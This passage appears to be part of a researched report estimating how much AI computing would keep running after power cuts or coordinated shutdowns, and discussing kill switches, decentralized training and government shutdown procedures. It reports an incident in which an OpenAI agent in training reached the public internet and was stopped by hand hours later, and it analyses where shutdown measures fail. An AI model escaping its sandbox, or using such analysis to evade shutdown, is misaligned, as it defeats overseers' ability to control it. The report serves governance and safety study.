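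Kazakhstan's experience applies to AI services in data centers, which users can't reach without an internet connection, but not to a model on someone's own laptop, which can keep working offline. However, AI models can't run on machines as small as those miners can use. A miner with half as much hardware still makes half as many guesses, but a computer with half the memory a model needs usually can't run it at a useful speed.

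Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is more like Folding@home. Zimmerman and colleagues chose the starting points for the simulations, and volunteers' machines ran them without contacting each other. Both depend on a working center that has to grow with the network. In March 2020, Folding@home's servers did not keep up with the network's growth, even though there was no power cut.

Bitcoin's recoveries are a poor guide to how training would recover. A miner is as useful as before once its power returns, while a training replica first has to catch up with the current model, which took about seven hours for new machines in Agora. Replicas that synchronize rarely can keep working when others are lost, but only if the shared model and the program that combines their updates survive. If all the machines in a training run lose power, months of progress depend on a checkpoint stored somewhere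 safe. Bitcoin's shared record also has to survive, but many computers around the world hold copies of it.

A dispersed network can become very large and stay large for years if its members earn money. Bitcoin uses about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. That averages about 16 GW, as much as the computing equipment at all 99 large AI sites on Epoch AI's list can draw. Folding@home, which relied on goodwill, shrank once the emergency had passed.

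However, mining hardware is cheap for the power it uses. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, which would buy only about one gigawatt-scale AI site. Mining chips can't run AI models, so this compares only their cost. Per gigawatt, the chips and buildings in Epoch AI's 10 GW design cost more than ten times as much as Bitcoin's. An owner of AI chips therefore loses far more money from an idle hour than a miner does, and has less reason to accept unreliable power in exchange for a lower price.

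## Estimates of what would keep running after a power cut

A power cut could stop one campus, one synchronous grid, or, if governments agreed on it, most of the large AI sites in the world. The estimates for these three cases rest on four assumptions:

- About 40 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide before the cut.
- The cut outlasts batteries and diesel, so chips keep running only at sites that generate their own electricity.
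- A frontier training run takes 10^26 FLOP and has to finish in 100 days. At 30% of peak speed, it needs about 19,000 H100-equivalents.
- A large model has a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or about 1,000 GB. With 80 GB per H100-equivalent, one copy needs 16 of them. That leaves 280 GB for users' texts, enough for about 400 conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

The third assumption is the weakest, because some runs are already larger than the assumed size. When Epoch AI launched its data center list, it projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 130 times the assumed number.

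| Case | H100-equivalents that stop | Still running | Copies of the model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | – | 40 million | 2.5 million |
| Colossus 2 loses power | 1.5 million | 38.5 million | 2.4 million |
| The Eastern Interconnection collapses | 20 million | 20 million | 1.25 million |
| Governments switch off the 99 large sites on Epoch AI's list | 17 million | 23 million | 1.4 million |
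| Governments switch off 90% of capacity outside China | 32 million | 8 million | 0.5 million |
| Governments switch off 90% of capacity everywhere | 36 million | 4 million | 0.25 million |

The last column assumes that every remaining chip runs the same model. The real number would be much lower, because chips are also used for other work. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

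### One campus

Losing Colossus 2 would stop any training job that needed the site, but other frontier runs would carry on.

Losing one large site could seriously affect a company. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, about 500,000 of them at New Carlisle. If it split its chips evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did, it needed about 595,000 to serve users. Without New Carlisle, it would have had about 690,000 left, enough to keep its whole service running with about 95,000 for research, a sixth of the usual number.

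Those 95,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. But a company also needs chips for experiments, which used more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than the final training runs did. Anthropic would probably have kept its products online and fallen behind in research until the power came back.

A data center campus that loses its grid connection can keep running on backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which this happened.

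### One synchronous grid

The Eastern Interconnection would be the worst grid to lose, since about half of the world's AI chips are in its area. Its collapse would leave about 20 million H100-equivalents running elsewhere. If a fifth of the chips in the area had their own lasting power supply, 24 million in total would keep running.

That fifth is a guess, but the real share may well grow. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that plans for the largest proposed campuses include building and operating their own off-grid power supply. Such a campus would keep running through a grid collapse, although it could still lose power if its generators or fuel supply failed.

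A collapse of the Texas grid would do much less damage. Texas accounts for about 16% of the computing equipment's power demand at the 99 listed sites. Even if it had that share of all the world's AI chips, the collapse would stop about 6 million H100-equivalents. The largest Texas site, Stargate Abilene, might keep some of its chips running. Epoch AI describes a plan to start the site on its own gas generators and connect it to the grid later.

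Frontier training could continue after a collapse of the eastern grid, but not at every company. Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI could train there if it had a recent checkpoint stored outside the blackout area. SpaceXAI would have little left because most of its computing power is in Memphis. Meta would lose Prometheus, and Anthropic would lose New Carlisle and the chips it rents in Memphis.

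Chatbots and other services would be short of chips. If the chips serving users had been 80% busy, losing half of them would leave the rest with demand equal to 160% of their capacity. Demand would fall, though, because many users would have lost power too. A company that normally used half its chips for research could also make up for losing half its total by using all its remaining chips to serve users.

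Home computers would be much less affected. Of the roughly 6 million gaming cards assumed to have enough memory for a 27-billion-parameter model, about 5.6 million would still have power.

### All large sites in cooperating countries

The result of a coordinated shutdown depends on which countries take part and how many sites they find. Switching off only the 99 sites on the public list, a few of which are in China, would leave more than half of the world's AI chips running.

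Governments could look for the other sites. If every country except China took part and they stopped 90% of the capacity outside China, about 8 million H100-equivalents would remain. Roughly half would be in China, and the rest at sites the governments had missed or considered too small. If China also took part and stopped 90% of its capacity, 4 million would remain. The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has published how much capacity is at sites of each size.

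Even 4 million chips is about 200 times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. But those chips would mostly be at small sites with many owners, so the site size above which governments cut power would matter more than the total number of chips. A 100 MW site could complete the run in about 23 days, a 10 MW site in about 230 days, and a 1 MW site in more than six years. An order that applied only above 100 MW would therefore leave running sites that could each train a model of this size, whereas a limit of 1 MW would rule that out at any single remaining site.

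Companies in the cooperating countries would presumably have to stop frontier training, even if they still had chips. If China stayed out, training would continue there, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, could complete the assumed run in about 19 days. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, so a shutdown without China would set the frontier back by months rather than years.

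The 6 million gaming cards would all keep working, because this case affects only data centers. On paper, they add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents, half as much as the data center chips still running after a shutdown that included China.

### When more sites make a run less reliable

The 10 GW design needs all 23 of its sites. If each is up 99% of the time and the sites fail independently, all 23 are up only 79% of the time:

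0.99^23 = 0.79

This run would be down for about 75 days a year, compared with less than four for a single site. If each site were up 99.99% of the time, which is Microsoft's target for Fairwater, all 23 would be up at the same time 99.8% of the time.

With software that can continue without a missing site, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, a run that needs any 22 of the 23 sites could continue 97.8% of the time, and one that needs any 21 could continue 99.8% of the time. If failures were independent, all 23 sites would almost never be down together.

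The 23 sites aren't independent, because they are all on the Eastern Interconnection. The table compares three cases in which each site is down 1% of the time, but for different reasons. The middle column assumes that the whole grid is down 0.1% of the time (an illustration, not a forecast) and that each site's other outages are local.

| | All outages are local | A tenth of outages are grid-wide | All outages are grid-wide |
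|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 sites up | 79% of the time | 81% | 99% |
| At least 22 sites up | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99% |
| No site up | practically never | about 9 hours a year | about 88 hours a year |

A shared grid slightly helps a run that needs every site, because outages that happen at the same time interrupt it only once. It hurts a run that can continue with some sites missing, because the spare sites protect that run from local failures but all lose power when the grid fails.

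If the sites were divided among three grids, each down 0.1% of the time independently of the others, at least one grid would be down about 0.3% of the time. All three would be down together only a billionth of the time, which would benefit a run that can continue with some sites missing.

### Dispersed chips and dispersed models

A surviving chip can run a model only if someone can load the model's parameters onto it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it can run on any chips with enough memory. A closed model such as Claude runs only where its developer, or a company working with the developer, holds the parameters.

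Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. These models therefore aren't limited to the campuses where they were trained. A developer may also license a model to a company that runs it on other hardware. But nobody outside these companies seems to have published a list of where the parameters are stored, so the number of copies of closed models that would survive a power cut is unknown.

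Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents survive the collapse of the eastern grid, and 5% of them are at sites that hold a particular closed model. Those sites could run at most 62,500 copies of it, whereas all the surviving chips together could run up to 1.25 million copies of an open-weight model. If the closed model's developer had kept its parameters only in the blackout area, no copies could run, even with 20 million working chips elsewhere.

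A company with one surviving copy could restore some of its service quickly. Sending 1,000 GB over a 10 Gbit/s line takes about 13 minutes, but the company would also need available chips at the receiving site and software that runs on them.

The five leading developers used about 38% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, some of them for research. Epoch AI thinks this share could change significantly over the next few years, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than the industry's in 2025. If closed models ran on a larger share of the world's chips, they would also run in more places, and a local power cut would stop a smaller part of each model's computing.

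### Network, cooling, repairs and coordination

The table at the start counts a chip as running if it has electricity. It needs several other things to do useful work.

Long fiber links need powered amplifiers along the way. A blackout between two sites can therefore cut their connection even if both still have electricity, which would stop a training run that synchronizes at every step.

**Cooling.** At Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, cooling and electrical losses account for about 29% of a site's power, so generators that can supply only the computing equipment wouldn't be enough to run the site.

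**Repairs.** Meta's latest figure for Prometheus is one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a copy running on 16 chips would be interrupted about once every 140 days on average. If nobody repaired or restarted anything, half of the copies would have stopped after about 97 days, although 96% of the chips would still be working. This calculation is pessimistic because a restart fixes many interruptions, but a person or program has to do it. Over months, a site with power but no staff would lose a much larger share of its output than of its chips.

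**Coordination.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that is connected to every job in which a research model produces output. OpenAI built the system to keep working when others fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself. A power cut that disabled it could therefore stop research jobs at sites that still had electricity, though OpenAI presumably runs it in more than one place to prevent that.

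These dependencies mostly make the estimates too high. They matter least for a model on someone's own computer, because the model needs only electricity and a working machine.

### The dispute over shutdown

Kryś and colleagues list a reduced ability to shut models down as one risk of decentralized training. They worry most about a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with each other and no company or server is in charge. No such network existed when they wrote, but one might train or run a model with no obvious place to intervene.

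Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate AI by controlling computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They think distributed training adds sites without adding many owners, because only around a dozen companies have data centers that could supply a frontier run. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share the data they collect on how customers use the hardware.

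The ownership figures mostly support Heim and Pilz. By Epoch AI's count, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an order to them would reach most of the chips, wherever they were. But if the other owners still had 29% of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, they would hold almost 12 million, hundreds of times what the assumed training run needs. Few of them could train a frontier model, but many could run an open-weight one, so Heim and Pilz's argument is much stronger for frontier training than for inference.

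It also concerns shutdown orders rather than power cuts. If one company owns 23 sites on different grids, a single order could stop them all, but a single power cut could not. A power cut could stop machines in one city that belong to hundreds of people, whereas a single order could not.

Reinforcement learning could make AI training harder to monitor because it needs less communication between chips. Transformer raised this possibility in 2025, when Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned that it was highly uncertain. Cursor's Composer 2 run has since used chips in several regions, but its trainer was in one cluster, so the authorities would still have had an obvious company to contact and an obvious place to cut the power.

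Epoch AI doubts that developers will gather frontier-scale computing power for training over the public internet this decade. Rahman (2026) modeled the question in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that large runs on small nodes look feasible at higher cost.

Epoch AI still argues that rules that depend on training taking place in large data centers can't cover models small enough to train on decentralized networks, and that the size limit for such models is rising. If the developers of such a model publish its parameters, shutting down the network afterwards doesn't stop others from running it.

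### Orders, software switches and electricity

Power cuts are only one way to stop an AI system, and usually not the fastest. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches* that a shutdown can target anything from a single chip or network address to a whole data center. Different organizations control these switches, and the broader ones disrupt more of the other users. Cutting power to a campus would stop the AI system, but also the jobs that hospitals and banks run there.

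OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives the fastest published figure. It reports that the company's central system, Control Room, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision. The figure applies to research jobs, not to all the copies that serve customers.

The rest of the process matters too, as an incident two months earlier shows. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The job should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after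 the alert. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since moved training to systems without internet access, and that jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects a connection. OpenAI hasn't shown that the new system would work in a real emergency, but stopping within 35 seconds would be a large improvement.

A government that wanted to cut the electricity would probably be much slower. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it quickly within the law. They place disconnection from the grid last in a sequence of six steps:

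1. The developer monitors the system and detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the system from the network and cancels its access to accounts.
3. The developer shuts the model down.
4. The data center's operator shuts the site down.
5. Authorities make network companies disconnect the site.
6. The utility cuts the site's power.

The last step, cutting the power, can fail if the site has backup power or the system also runs on chips abroad. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. If companies refused to act, the realistic option would be court action, and a power cut would be a weak fallback at best. Colgan and colleagues also point out that the sites that could run a model are smaller and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

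Lawmakers have focused on who should give the order. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would give that power to the Homeland Security secretary, while one from Senator John Kennedy would leave it with the companies. Colgan and colleagues object that such proposals don't settle how anyone would carry out the order.

RAND, a US research organization, has looked at a more extreme case, in which a dangerous AI has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three responses that the United States could in theory start alone and at short notice:

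- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, metal-clad ones by a factor of about ten, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.
- A shutdown of the global internet would disrupt essential services everywhere, and probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes.
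- Specialized AI programs could hunt down the rogue system. They don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a situation is much more important. The paper leaves out cutting power to data centers because that works only locally, but Vermeer says local measures are likely to be a critical part of any overall strategy. Vermeer's pessimism applies to a model already running in many countries on hardware with many owners. Power cuts would be far more effective against a closed model at a few known sites, if the authorities could also stop the backup generators.
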